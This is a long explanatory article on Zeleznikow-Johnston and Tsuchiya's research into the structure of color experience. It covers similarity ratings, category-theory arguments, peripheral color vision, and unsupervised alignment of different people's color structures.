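# Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston's research with Nao Tsuchiya on the structure of conscious experience

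## What is the qualia structure approach, and what is Zeleznikow-Johnston's part in it?

The qualia structure approach is a method in consciousness science for studying experiences through the relations among them. People can't directly show others their experience of red, but they can report that red looks more like orange than like blue, and they can make such comparisons for hundreds of pairs of colors. Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and Naotsugu (Nao) Tsuchiya, neuroscientists at Monash University in Australia, collect many of these reports and study how much the patterns in them reveal about the experiences themselves.

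In this research, "qualia" (singular "quale") are the qualities of conscious experience, such as what it is like to see green or feel a toothache. Philosophers often build more into the word, for instance that qualia are private or beyond description. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, assume only that some properties of experience show up in relations that people can report, and take no position on whether experience also has an incommunicable core. The qualia structure is the pattern of these relations, especially similarity. A quale usually means one aspect of experience, like the redness of a sunset, though Tsuchiya, Bruza and colleagues (2025), in *Quantum-like Qualia hypothesis*, also use the word for everything a person experiences at a given moment.

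Much of this approach is old. Fleming and Shea (2024) describe a long tradition in psychology and philosophy that treats experiences as forming a "quality space", and color-order systems such as Munsell's have long arranged colors by similarity. In *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, the philosopher Keith Allen says the new part is the computation the researchers use to compare one structure with another.

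### The people and the division of labor

Before studying color, Zeleznikow-Johnston completed a PhD at the University of Melbourne in 2019 on how genetic and environmental factors affect cognition in healthy and diseased brains, according to the Foresight Institute's profile *Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston*. He also wrote *The Future Loves You*, a book for general readers that argues for giving dying people access to brain preservation, but the color research does not depend on that argument.

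Tsuchiya heads the wider program, which he calls the Qualia Structure Paradigm. Closer to Truth's *Tsuchiya's Relational Approach to Qualia*, a summary that Tsuchiya verified in July 2025, presents it as a methodology more than a theory of consciousness. Still, Tsuchiya hopes eventually to define consciousness by describing how experiences relate to one another.

Zeleznikow-Johnston's part in the program is mostly experimental. He led the study of color in peripheral vision and co-wrote the studies on young children and on language models. He and Tsuchiya designed and ran the behavioral part of the program's largest color experiment, which used 93 colors. Genji Kawakita and Masafumi Oizumi, of the University of Tokyo, conceived the analysis, which matches one group's structure to another's without using color labels. Ken Takeda joined later and did much of the analysis with them. Tsuchiya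 wrote the papers on the program's mathematical philosophy with other co-authors, so the claims in them are not Zeleznikow-Johnston's.

### From a flash of color to a map

Each trial in the 93-color experiment takes a few seconds. A cross appears in the center of the screen for 250 milliseconds. Two colored disks then appear on opposite sides of the center, against gray, for another 250 milliseconds. After the disks vanish, the participant rates the similarity of their colors from 0 (most similar) to 7 (most dissimilar). Kawakita and colleagues showed the disks only briefly because people differ in how long they fixate on a color when they can look for as long as they like.

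With only a few colors, one person can rate every pair, and the ratings fill a dissimilarity matrix. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Invented ratings | Red | Orange | Yellow | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Orange | 2 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Yellow | 4 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Blue | 6 | 7 | 6 | 0 |

An embedding turns such a table into a map by placing four points so that the distances between them match the ratings. Two dimensions are almost enough here. With red at (0, 0), orange at (2, 0), yellow at (2.75, 2.9) and blue at (−2.25, 5.6), every distance is within 0.1 of its rating except yellow to blue, which is 5.7 instead of 6. A third dimension would remove that error. The coordinates themselves mean nothing, since rotating or flipping the whole map doesn't change the distances.

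In the study by Kawakita and colleagues, 93 colors made 4,371 pairs, counting each color paired with itself, but each participant with ordinary color vision rated only 162 of them, twice each. The team excluded anyone whose two sets of ratings correlated below 0.5. They pooled the ratings of 128 people at a time and fitted an embedding to them, with the colors as points in a 20-dimensional space. They then computed the dissimilarity matrix from the distances between the points, which let the fitted model fill gaps in the ratings. The result describes a group. The team estimates that a reliable structure for a single person would require more than 4,000 trials from that person.

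Kawakita and colleagues acknowledge that similarity ratings may not measure experience alone. Someone might call two patches similar because both are "green", so the rating would partly reflect a word or concept. They treat any measured structure as an approximation that covers at most one aspect of color experience. They also say other tasks, such as asking people to tell apart two nearly identical colors, could give a finer picture. Another possible source of error is that participants worked online on their own screens, which may have shown the same color differently.

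### Why relations might be enough

Tsuchiya's case for studying relations comes from category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes things by how they connect. A category consists of objects and arrows between them. Every object has an arrow to itself, and an arrow from A to B combines with an arrow from B to C to make an arrow from A to C. The Yoneda lemma, a basic result of the field, implies that an object's relations to all the objects in its category determine it "up to isomorphism", meaning that two objects with the same relations to everything in the category are interchangeable within it.

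Tsuchiya and Saigo (2021), in *A relational approach to consciousness*, apply this to experience. In what they make clear is a toy example, the objects are the colors of a red sunset, a red crayon and red wine, and an arrow means "nearly indistinguishable in color". One weakness of the example is that small differences add up. Le (2025), a mathematician at Oxford, points out in the talk *Enriched Categories Applied to Qualia Spaces* that green is similar to turquoise and turquoise is similar to blue, but green is not similar to blue. Because the arrows don't chain in this way, they don't form a category.

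The repair is to replace the yes-or-no arrow with a number. Tsuchiya, Phillips and Saigo (2022), in *Enriched category as a model of qualia structure*, use a graded dissimilarity d, of just the sort that fills the table above. The rules for arrows then become rules for numbers:

- d(X, X) = 0: a color does not differ from itself.
- d(X, Z) ≤ d(X, Y) + d(Y, Z): going by way of a third color is never a shortcut. This is the triangle inequality. In the table, red to yellow is 4, and the route through orange is 2 + 3 = 5.

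In this setting, the relevant part of the lemma has a short proof. Suppose colors A and B are equally dissimilar to every color X in the set, so that d(A, X) = d(B, X). Since B is in the set, we can take X to be B. Then d(A, B) = d(B, B) = 0, so A and B do not differ.

The proof uses the comparison of A with B, though. Tsuchiya and Saigo note that the list of relations includes this comparison, but they also recommend the lemma for cases where nobody can compare A and B directly, and there it is less useful. If three colors A, B and C are each at distance 5 from the other two, A and B have the same relation to C but still differ. Two people's reds are the extreme case because no one can rate one against the other, so the researchers have to compare whole structures.

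There is a larger gap between the mathematics and the conclusion. The lemma characterizes an object within a category, relative to whatever relations someone has chosen as arrows, so it cannot establish that an experience consists only of its relations. Tsuchiya and Saigo openly present this claim as a hypothesis: "the essence of the color experiences resides in relations with other colors". In support, they note that patients with brain damage can lose all color in part of the visual field. They write that there is no clinical report of a patient who lost only red, whereas people often forget single words. This fits the hypothesis, but it would fit equally well if the same patch of brain tissue handled every color for a given region of the visual field, so it is weak evidence for the hypothesis.

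Tsuchiya and Saigo also consider an objection about an imaginary creature, Karl. Karl judges that one T-shape is more like a second than a third, and we infer that Karl has three experiences related in the same way. But we cannot tell from the three judgments whether these are experiences of red, of green, or of smells. Tsuchiya and Saigo answer that three judgments are far too few, and that a large enough web of relations would determine the experience. More relations do rule out more candidates, but the hypothesis assumes that enough of them would leave only one. Their answer therefore gives no reason to abandon the view that red has a character beyond its place in the web.

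It is also an open question whether color experiences form a category. Le finds that the lemma applies to a relation between pairs only if every item bears the relation to itself and if, whenever A bears it to B and B bears it to C, A also bears it to C. Le asks what happens to the program if qualia meet no such condition. Tsuchiya treats this as something to find out. According to the summary of *Precision phenomenology*, his grant from the Foundational Questions Institute (FQxI), the project begins by testing whether qualia and their similarities satisfy the requirements.

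### When the order of presentation matters

Similarity may depend on the direction of comparison. The psychologist Amos Tversky argued in 1977 that people judge North Korea to be more like China than China is like North Korea. If color similarity also depends on direction, a map of colors as points misrepresents it, because the distance between two points is the same in both directions.

Epping, Fisher and colleagues (2023), a team that included Zeleznikow-Johnston and Tsuchiya, looked for the effect in colors in *A Quantum Geometric Framework for Modeling Color Similarity Judgments*. They used nine evenly spaced hues and showed the two colors of each pair one after the other, with a quarter of a second between them. Forty participants remained after exclusions, and each rated every ordered pair four times. Of the 36 pairs of different colors, six showed a significant effect of order, and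 two still did after correction for the number of tests. That is a small number, especially since the team had favored colors they thought likely to show asymmetry. Still, the asymmetries were probably not all noise, because a crude measure of how much each color stands out accounted for a quarter of their variation. In its summary, Closer to Truth describes similarity judgments as "often" asymmetric, which is more than these data support.

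To model such effects, Epping and colleagues borrowed the mathematics of quantum theory, without claiming that quantum physics does anything special in the brain. Each color becomes a line through the origin, where the standard model has a point. The participant's state of mind becomes an arrow of length one. To judge A and then B, the model projects the arrow onto line A and then projects the result onto line B. The squared length of what remains is the similarity:

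similarity (A then B) = cos²(angle from state to A) × cos²(angle from A to B)

Suppose the lines for A and B are 60° apart and the state lies between them, 20° from A and 40° from B (invented numbers again). A then B gives 0.88 × 0.25 = 0.22, while B then A gives 0.59 × 0.25 = 0.15. The second factor is the same in both orders, so the difference comes from where the state started.

The team tried three explanations for why it would start nearer to one color: people attend more to the first or to the second color, something carries over from the previous trial, or some colors grab attention. The best version of the quantum model includes only the first explanation and has one adjustable parameter per participant. It scored 235.6 on a standard measure that penalizes extra parameters, where lower is better, while the best distance model scored 252.0. The distance model fitted the ratings more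 closely, but it scored worse because it needed nine adjustable parameters.

The winning version's equations rule out order effects. Its single parameter sets how far the state leans toward whichever color came first or second. Swapping the colors also swaps the lean, so the model gives A then B exactly the same similarity as B then A. Adding a measure of how strongly each color grabs attention allows order effects but barely changes the score (236.0). The model does outperform distance models, but this isn't evidence that order effects in color need quantum mathematics.

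The same ratings bear on the category theory. Epping and colleagues converted them to similarities between 0 and 1 and checked a version of the triangle inequality, in which the similarity of A to C must be at least the similarity of A to B times that of B to C. They found more violations than their model predicted, and in a different pattern. An enriched category allows asymmetry, since neither of its two rules requires d(X, Y) to equal d(Y, X), but it must satisfy the triangle inequality. Another way of converting ratings into distances might remove some of the violations, so they are a warning for Tsuchiya's program but far from a refutation.

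Tsuchiya has since developed the quantum approach further, without Zeleznikow-Johnston as a co-author. Tsuchiya and colleagues propose that some qualia have no definite value until a person attends to them, and that attending changes them, so no fixed point in a space could represent them. The 93-color experiment cannot test these proposals. Its two disks appear at the same time, so neither color comes first, and its matrix comes from straight-line distances between fitted points, which are symmetric and obey the triangle inequality whatever the participants answered.

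## Does color look the same at the edge of vision as at the center?

People can rate how a red patch straight ahead compares with one off to the side, although they can't compare their own red with another person's. Zeleznikow-Johnston and Tsuchiya used such ratings to test whether the whole visual scene looks colored, as most people say it does. Many philosophers and scientists have concluded that color at the edge of vision is an illusion, because cones, the light-sensitive cells behind color vision, are densely packed at the center of the retina and sparser away from it.

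In slides for a talk in Padua, Tsuchiya (2025) places the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene on the side that considers rich peripheral experience an illusion, and the philosopher David Chalmers and the neuroscientists Giulio Tononi and Victor Lamme on the other. Beatson, Metzger and Toscani (2026), in *How Does Peripheral Vision Feel Rich?*, summarize Dennett's argument that people can find out about almost anything in view by moving their eyes or attention to it, and mistake this easy access for an experience they were having all along. If Dennett is right, nobody needs to explain how a poor retina produces a rich experience, because people only falsely believe they have one.

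### Cones and patch size

The drop in cone density away from the center of vision is weaker evidence for poor peripheral color vision than it seems. Beatson and colleagues note that density falls by more than a factor of ten within the central few tens of degrees. (A degree of visual angle is about a centimeter at arm's length.) But Cohen, Botch and Robertson (2020), who doubt that people see color everywhere, point out in *The limits of color awareness during active, real-world vision* that the outer retina still has roughly 4,000 cones per square millimeter. A degree covers about 0.3 mm of retina, so at that density a disk with a radius of 4.5° would fall on more than 20,000 cones.

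Target size matters a great deal. Small colored targets become harder to tell apart as they move outward, partly because a target of fixed size stimulates less of the visual cortex. Tyler (2015) argues that researchers should enlarge their stimuli in proportion to their distance from the center of vision, and that with suitable scaling people can discriminate colors equally well across the visual field. Many studies kept the size constant. Rozhkova, Belokopytov and colleagues (2022), in *A simple method for comparing peripheral and central color vision*, also complain that most of what scientists know about peripheral color comes from small stimuli.

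However, someone could distinguish red from green perfectly well while both looked washed out, so being able to tell colors apart doesn't show that they look normal. Webster, Halen and colleagues (2010), in *Colour appearance and compensation in the near periphery*, measured appearance directly. A pigment that filters light over the central retina thins out quickly away from the center, so the same light ought to look different 8° away. Their participants chose the lights that looked white, purely one hue, or an even mix of two. The choices at 0° and 8° were much more alike than the change in the retina predicted, so the visual system apparently compensates for much of the difference, at least at 8°, which is still close to the center.

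*What is visible across the visual field?* (2021) gives a more general reason not to infer appearance from sensitivity, borrowed from the vision scientist Stuart Anstis. Central vision doesn't look blurred just because we can't see bacteria with it. Likewise, peripheral vision need not look blurred just because it misses fine detail. This argument works well for detail but less well for color, because a weak color signal might produce a pale color, and people can see paleness.

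### The 2023 experiment

In *Are Color Experiences the Same across the Visual Field?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Aizawa and colleagues (2023) examined the question out to 60° from the center of vision. Tsuchiya calls the study a registered report, meaning that the journal reviewed the plan before the team collected the data. The published abstract is still in the plan's future tense ("we will obtain similarity relationships"). Fixing the plan in advance was useful because Tsuchiya had already co-written a 2017 paper defending the richness of visual experience. The team designed the experiment to give clear evidence either way.

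People took part online and in the laboratory. An ordinary screen reaches only about 5° to 10° from the point of gaze, according to Tsuchiya's slides. On a flat screen at arm's length, a patch 60° out would be almost a meter from the center, so the laboratory part used special far-field displays.

The team tried to remove three influences that could make the periphery seem more colorful than it is. A quick eye movement can bring a peripheral patch into central vision. Memory can supply the color of something a person looked at a moment ago. People also expect a lawn to be green, whether or not they can see its color. According to the slides, the display lasted 250 milliseconds, which left little time to look directly at the patch. In a companion experiment, Epping and colleagues showed two plain patches at once, so participants had no earlier patch to remember and no familiar object to suggest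 a color.

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues found that, for large stimuli, the similarity relations between colors at 60° were equivalent to those in central vision. They conclude that this result challenges the widespread view that peripheral color experiences are illusory. The stimuli must be large because people perceive the colors of small targets poorly far from the center.

### Comparing the center with the edge

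Colors at the edge of vision could have the same similarity relations as colors at the center and still look different. Suppose every hue shifted one step around the color circle at the edge of vision, so that red looked orange, orange looked yellow, and so on. Neighboring hues would still be neighbors, and if the steps were equal, ratings among peripheral colors would match ratings among central ones. The shift would show up only if a person rated a central color against a peripheral one. The ratings below are invented, and 0 means identical colors.

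| Pair | No change | Every hue shifts one step | Every color fades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central red, central orange | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Peripheral red, peripheral orange | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Central red, peripheral red | 0 | 2 | 3 |

Similarity ratings between colors in the periphery might reveal fading, since faded colors look more alike, but participants could also spread their ratings over more of the scale, which would hide the fading. Ratings of center-to-periphery pairs would reveal both changes.

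In Tsuchiya's slides, the study's matrix has central and peripheral colors along both sides, so it includes pairs with one of each. The companion experiment by Epping and colleagues used the same three kinds of comparison. Fifty online participants rated the same nine colors as in the test of order effects. The design called for 81 trials with two central patches, 81 with two peripheral patches and 81 with one of each. The peripheral patches were either the same size as the central ones or magnified.

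The mixed pairs also allow the direct comparison that the Yoneda argument requires, which two people cannot make between their experiences. The equivalence that Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues report is therefore evidence against a common shift, to the extent that it is based on mixed pairs.

Ratings are coarse, however. A slight tint may not move a rating from 0 to 1, and color names may sway the ratings here too. Other methods do find differences. In *Daylights with high melanopsin stimulation appear reddish in fovea* (2023), eight participants judged whitish lights that were identical under standard color formulas but differed in how strongly they stimulated melanopsin, a light-sensitive pigment outside the rods and cones. More stimulation made several of the lights look greener in the periphery but redder at the center. Metzger, Valsecchi and Toscani (2026), in *Enhanced memory colour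 in peripheral vision*, also cite older experiments in which peripheral colors often looked paler and shifted in hue. The 2023 ratings are good evidence that the broad pattern of colors holds at 60°, but small differences in appearance could well remain.

### Color that vanishes unnoticed

Cohen and colleagues tested conditions closer to everyday vision. They put 160 people in virtual reality headsets and let them explore filmed scenes, such as a symphony rehearsal, with no task. The fifth scene was fully in color for seven seconds. Over the next five seconds, the software gradually removed color from the periphery, and for the last eight seconds only a circle that followed the person's gaze was in color.

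The experimenters then asked four questions, starting with whether the person had noticed anything strange and ending with whether the colors had seemed different. When the circle had a radius of 10°, covering less than 5% of the visual field, 30% of participants had noticed nothing. That share rose to 50% at 17.5°, 65% at 25° and 83% at 32.5°. When the experimenters put participants back in the scene and pointed out the gray, all of them could see it, so the limit was not in the retina. Cohen and colleagues think that attention stays close to the point of gaze as people look around, and that clutter in natural scenes makes the periphery harder to perceive.

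They also asked 20 people to watch for the loss of color and press a button when it happened. These participants detected it half the time when the gray began about 37.5° from their gaze. The display reached only 45° to the sides, so little of the picture was completely gray. But the software faded the color gradually from 4° outward, and a point 20° out would already have lost about half of it, so people missed a substantial change even while searching for it.

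These findings do not contradict the 2023 experiment, and Cohen and colleagues say their results are consistent with earlier measurements of peripheral color sensitivity. Zeleznikow-Johnston's participants judged the color of a large patch, while Cohen's participants wandered through a busy scene and later reported whether anything had changed. People may be able to experience color at 60° without doing so all the time.

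Missing a change also does not show that a person never experienced the color. Someone who overlooks the gray may have experienced color and then gray without comparing them, continued to experience color that the brain supplied, or had little definite experience of the periphery all along. In all three cases, the person would answer "no" to the experimenters' questions. Cohen and colleagues favor the explanation that people were unaware of the loss, because they find it hard to believe that people would notice such a striking change and immediately forget it. They grant that their method cannot rule out forgetting, or an experience that people could not access when asked.

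Hawkins, Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Color diversity judgments in peripheral vision*, varied attention more directly. They flashed a ring of 24 colored letters about 21° from the center for 300 milliseconds and told 21 students to attend to one quarter of it. The students then judged whether the colors in that quarter, or in the rest of the ring, were varied or similar. They were right 74.4% of the time for the attended quarter and 66.3% for the rest, where guessing would give 50%. Their ratings of how clearly they had seen the colors averaged 2.18 and 1.99 out of 4, respectively, with 2 meaning a vague sense that the letters were colored. The students evidently saw some color with little attention, but not much of it vividly.

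### Memory for objects and scenes

If the eyes deliver only some of the color, memory might supply more. People who adjust a picture of a banana until it looks gray often make it slightly blue, as if a truly gray banana still looked a little yellow to them. Metzger and colleagues predicted that this effect would grow in the periphery, where the color signal is noisier. Their model averages what the eyes deliver with what the person remembers, and gives more weight to whichever varies less:

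weight of memory = (1/variance of memory) ÷ (1/variance of memory + 1/variance of the signal)

Suppose memory has a variance of 9 and the signal a variance of 1 (invented numbers). Memory then gets a weight of 0.1. If the signal's variance rises to 3, memory's weight rises to 0.25.

In their first experiment, 12 people adjusted pictures of fruit and vegetables at the center of vision and 10° away. The effect was stronger in the periphery and around zero at the center, where the team did not reproduce the classic finding, possibly because their measurements were noisy. In a later experiment, people saw one banana at the center and another 8° out for 200 milliseconds and chose the grayer one. The outer banana looked grayest when it was shifted toward blue by about 9% of the distance from gray to its natural yellow. For a plain disk, the shift was under 1%. The team excluded 25 of the 45 participants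 for failing attention checks, but the difference held when they included everyone. An effect of this size could make a dull banana look somewhat yellower, but could hardly make a gray street look colorful.

Zivsak, Mynick and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive scene memory enhances peripheral color awareness during active vision*, studied memory for whole scenes. Twelve people learned five scenes in virtual reality. Before turning their heads toward a familiar view, half of them saw the neighboring part of the scene and half saw plain gray. On the last trial, the view had color only in a central circle. Two of the six people who had previewed the scene noticed the missing color, and none of the six who had seen gray did. This difference could easily be chance. Its direction also fits poorly with the idea that memory fills in missing color, since filling in should make the loss harder to notice.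 It fits better with the idea that memory creates an expectation of color, which the gray surroundings violate.

Central vision can influence the periphery too. Beatson and colleagues describe the uniformity illusion, in which people stare at the middle of a display whose outer part differs from it, for example in color. After several seconds, people often report that the outer part seems to take on the color of the middle. The effect usually requires staring for much longer than people normally look at anything, so it may play a smaller part in daily life.

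### What kind of illusion?

The 2023 experiment is strong evidence against the claim that the outer retina is too poor to support color experience. Memory for familiar objects also can't explain how people judge the color of a plain patch. However, the uniformity illusion and the banana experiments show that the brain sometimes adds or alters peripheral color. The 2023 result is compatible with this, so peripheral color can still be called "illusory" in that sense.

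Dennett's argument is harder to test. He can accept that people experience color at 60° when they attend to it, because he holds that attention is one of the ways they get the information. Tsuchiya's slides mention a "refrigerator illusion", named after the light that is on whenever anyone opens the door to check. Asking people to rate a peripheral patch likewise makes them attend to it, so equivalent ratings cannot show that people already experienced color there before anyone asked.

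Beatson and colleagues offer some evidence against the simpler skeptical view that people just overrate their peripheral vision. In one experiment, people judged the tilt of striped patches at the center of vision and 30° away, with the contrast adjusted so that they did equally well at both. They were less confident about the outer patches, but more confident in the periphery when they had to recognize types of natural scene. So people were not generally overconfident about their peripheral vision, although neither task involved color.

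The unresolved question is whether people experience color they aren't attending to. Defenders of rich experience think people can, even without noticing or reporting it, while skeptics see no reason to posit an experience that doesn't affect what a person can report. Similarity ratings could narrow the disagreement if people can give them while a second task occupies their attention. Tsuchiya's slides list a 2025 project that compares similarity structures with and without attention, but for objects instead of colors.

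## Can two people's color experiences be compared without assuming that they match?

Two people who agree that tomatoes are red and grass is green might still see different colors. In the inverted spectrum thought experiment, which goes back to John Locke, a tomato looks to one person the way grass looks to another, and vice versa. Both people learned the word "red" from things like tomatoes, so they apply it to the same objects and never notice a difference.

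Nobody can rate one person's red against another's, but researchers can compare the two people's dissimilarity matrices. Neuroscientists usually do this with a supervised comparison, in which they put the colors in the same order in both matrices, so that red lines up with red, and calculate how strongly the entries correlate. Kawakita and colleagues object that this rules out in advance the possibility that one person's "red" is another's "blue". A low correlation could mean that the two structures are unrelated, or that they are the same structure with the colors in different positions. A high correlation doesn't show whether another pairing of colors would fit just as well, because the method tests only one.

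In unsupervised alignment, the researchers remove the color labels and search for the pairing of colors that fits best. If red then pairs with red, they have found this match instead of assuming it.

### How the algorithm finds a matching

Kawakita and colleagues use an algorithm called Gromov-Wasserstein optimal transport (GWOT), which starts from two dissimilarity matrices, D and D′. D_ij is the dissimilarity between colors i and j, and D′_kl is the dissimilarity between unlabeled points k and l.

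The result is a matching plan, Γ, with a row for each color and a column for each unnamed point. The researchers compare it to a plan for moving sand. Each of the n colors starts with a pile of size 1/n, each point must receive 1/n, and Γ_ik is the amount that goes from color i to point k. Every row and every column of Γ therefore adds up to 1/n, so the plan can't send all the colors to one convenient point. The best plan is the one with the lowest cost:

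cost = Σ (D_ij − D′_kl)² Γ_ik Γ_jl, summed over all i, j, k and l

If color i is matched to point k and color j to point l, the distance between the two colors should equal the distance between the two points. The total mismatch is the sum of the squared differences between these distances, each weighted by how strongly i is matched to k and j to l.

Suppose Ann rates red and orange as 1 apart, orange and green as 3, and red and green as 4 (invented numbers). Ben has rated the same three patches, but we have hidden their colors and call them x, y and z. His ratings are 4 for x and y, 1 for y and z, and 3 for x and z. We can match x, y and z to Ann's colors in six ways. The mismatch score for each is 2/9 of the sum of the squared differences between Ann's and Ben's ratings, because the formula counts every pair of patches twice and weights each term by 1/3 × 1/3.

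| Red | Orange | Green | Squared errors (red-orange, orange-green, red-green) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y | z | x | 0 + 0 + 0 | 0 |
| z | y | x | 0 + 1 + 1 | 0.44 |
| x | z | y | 4 + 4 + 0 | 1.78 |
| x | y | z | 9 + 4 + 1 | 3.11 |
| z | x | y | 4 + 1 + 9 | 3.11 |
| y | x | z | 9 + 0 + 9 | 4.00 |

Only the first pairing leaves no mismatch between the two sets of ratings. Now we can look up the labels. If y was the red patch, z the orange one and x the green one, Ann's and Ben's structures match color for color. But if y was the green patch and x the red one, Ben's green has the place in his structure that red has in Ann's, and the ratings show an inverted spectrum. In that case, a supervised comparison of the same ratings would give a correlation of only 0.14, suggesting that the structures have little in common, even though they are identical except that red and green are exchanged.

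With 93 colors there are more than 10¹⁴⁴ possible pairings, too many for any computer to check. GWOT instead starts with a random plan and repeatedly improves it, but it can get stuck at a plan that no small change would improve. To reduce this risk, Kawakita and colleagues subtract an entropy term, ε × H(Γ), from the mismatch score that the search minimizes. Entropy is higher when a plan spreads each color over many points, so the term makes the search less likely to settle too early on a poor one-to-one matching. They also ran the search 200 times for each comparison, with different values of ε and random starting plans, and kept the plan with the lowest mismatch score, calculated without the entropy term.

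The researchers use the color labels only for scoring. They choose the plan by its cost, so they can't pick one because it matches red with red. To score the plan, they check whether the largest entry in each color's row of Γ is in the column for the same physical color. The matching rate is the share of colors that pass.

### Structures that match in several ways

Now suppose that Ann's three colors are all 3 apart, and so are Ben's. All six ways of pairing their colors match perfectly, so we can't tell from the ratings which of Ben's colors corresponds to Ann's red. If Ben's experiences of red and green were swapped relative to Ann's, his ratings and words would still be the same as hers.

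More data doesn't solve this problem. In *More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry*, Xu and Kanan (2026) prove that if relabeling a structure leaves all its distances unchanged, it also turns every matching into another that fits exactly as well. For example, nine hues evenly spaced on a circle have 18 equally good matchings, because the circle can turn to nine positions, or flip over and turn to nine more. In a standard computer model of color, increasing the number of hues around the circle from 6 to 72 didn't remove the problem, but varying how vivid and how bright the colors were did.

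Xu and Kanan also measure how close a set of colors is to having this problem. Among the relabelings that move at least half the colors by more than a quarter of the set's width, they look for the one that least changes the similarities between colors. Under the standard model, that change is exactly 0 for nine evenly spaced hues and 0.33 for the 93 colors that Kawakita and colleagues used. The 93 colors avoid the problem because they also vary in vividness and brightness.

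People's hue circle isn't perfectly regular either. Xu and Kanan reanalyzed similarity ratings of nine evenly spaced hues from a study that Tsuchiya co-wrote. Rotating the hues produced a mismatch of 0.26 in the ratings, compared with at most 0.003 in the standard model. With 320 restarts, the alignment recovered the correct matching every time, compared with 62% of the time with five restarts. So if one person's hues were rotated relative to another's, good enough ratings from both people should reveal it, even with only nine colors.

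### The results for 93 colors

Kawakita and colleagues applied the method to 426 color-neurotypical and 257 color-atypical participants. Everyone in the second group had described themselves as color blind, and the team checked this with a version of the Ishihara test, in which people look for a number among colored dots. The team removed people who could read most of the plates that require ordinary color vision, and included plates that color-blind people can read to catch anyone faking color blindness. After these checks, 47% of the self-described color-blind volunteers remained, and most of them probably had some degree of red-green color blindness.

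The team drew two separate groups of 128 people, took 75 ratings from each person, fitted a structure to each group and aligned the two structures. It did this 20 times for each kind of comparison. The table below gives the average share of colors for which the correct match ranked first, in the top three, or in the top five. The last column gives the ordinary supervised correlation for one example pair of groups.

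| Groups compared | Best match | Best three | Best five | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both color-neurotypical | 51% | 83% | 94% | 0.88 |
| Both color-atypical | 57% | 87% | 95% | 0.91 |
| One of each | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% | 0.66 |
| Chance | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% | |

Most of the errors behind the 51% rate for people with the same kind of color vision seem to be mix-ups between similar colors, since many of the 93 colors look almost alike. When Xu and Kanan reran the 93-color data with a different version of the algorithm, every run swapped at least one pair of nearly identical colors. But with enough restarts, the average error fell to about 5% of the set's width, and no run scrambled the colors on a large scale.

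Kawakita and colleagues describe the comparisons within a population partly as a check that the method works where it should. This modest description is right, since two random samples from one population should produce similar averages. The 20 repetitions also add less evidence than they seem to. Each one reshuffles nearly the same people, because two groups of 128 include all but one of the 257 color-atypical participants. The more informative finding is that color similarity is irregular enough for the algorithm to locate red among 93 unlabeled points.

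The failure between the populations is more surprising because the two tables had a lot in common, with a correlation of 0.66. In that example, the best plan matched only 1.1% of the colors correctly, which is the chance rate. In the team's simulations, matching ranged from almost perfect to chance for pairs of structures with correlations of about 0.7. Kawakita and colleagues think a local difference caused the failure. Reddish and greenish colors lie close together in the color-atypical structure and far apart in the other.

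The 3.8% figure does not measure how much color experience the two populations share, because a matching can fail as a whole even when most of the distances agree, for instance if the best-fitting plan flips the structure over. But ambiguity alone does not explain the failure. The structures do differ, since the smallest mismatch the algorithm could find was consistently larger between the populations than within them.

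Some of that difference could come from the experiment itself. Color-neurotypical participants answered on a scale from 0 to 7, while color-atypical participants answered from −4 to +4 with no zero, and the disks appeared in slightly different positions. People may spread their answers differently over the two scales, which would lower the fit between the populations without affecting the comparisons within them. But it's hard to see why a change of scale would lead people to rate reds and greens as more similar, which is what one would expect from red-green color blindness.

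### From groups to individuals

The inverted spectrum is about two individuals, and comparing groups can miss differences between individuals. If one person in ten had an unusual color structure, each random group of 128 would contain about 13 such people. The two groups' averages would still be alike, and the alignment would succeed. Oizumi likewise said in a University of Tokyo press release that the team could say nothing about individual differences without aligning individuals.

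The obstacle is the time that testing takes. Participants with ordinary color vision needed about 40 minutes for 344 trials. At that rate, one person would need around eight hours to complete the 4,000 or more trials that the team thinks necessary. In October 2025, Tsuchiya listed a study of individuals by Togashi and colleagues among the project's ongoing and future work.

Zimnicki and Rogers (2025), in *Triadic comparisons reveal representational motifs in human color perception*, have already measured individual structures with another task. Participants compared 58 colors, three at a time, and the researchers fitted a three-dimensional map to some of each person's answers. A person's own map predicted their remaining answers better than other people's maps or a standard color space did, so the differences between maps aren't just noise. The maps also fell into two clusters, one with more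 distinct color categories and one in which colors blended together more continuously.

Using one person's map to predict another's answers assumes that each color patch has the same place in both maps, so this test is supervised and can't address the inverted spectrum directly. It does show differences between people that averages hide. Each random group in the 93-color study probably contained both types of people, and we can't tell from the result whether a person of one type would align with a person of the other. *Principal bundle geometry of qualia* (2026), a theoretical paper, predicts that the learned part of qualia structure varies from person to person. It suggests using GWOT to test whether two people match color by color or only category by category.

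### What a perfect match would leave open

Even if Ann and Ben each completed all the trials and their structures matched perfectly, Kawakita and colleagues would not conclude that they have the same experiences, because they regard matching structure as necessary for that but not sufficient. As a caution, they mention their own finding that a language model's color judgments can be aligned with people's, which they don't take as evidence that the model sees anything.

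The claim that two experiences must have the same structure to be the same applies to the experiences themselves, but the researchers only have ratings. If Ben avoids the ends of the rating scale and Ann doesn't, their measured structures could differ even though their experiences are the same.

In 1999, the psychologist Stephen Palmer explained why structure isn't sufficient, calling the reason the "isomorphism constraint". Two structures are isomorphic if their items can be paired so that all the relations match. Palmer argued that behavior can reveal a person's color experiences only up to isomorphism. Ratings, names and sorting all depend on how colors relate to one another, so if Ben's experiences had the same relations as Ann's but a different character, he would respond to colors just as she does.

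Some of the possible differences are exchanges of familiar colors. Palmer concluded that reversing the rainbow would disturb the relations among colors, but that three other exchanges might preserve them, depending on which color categories matter. Detailed ratings could rule out exchanges like these if the structure has no symmetry, but not the possibility that Ben's experiences are all of a kind that Ann has never had.

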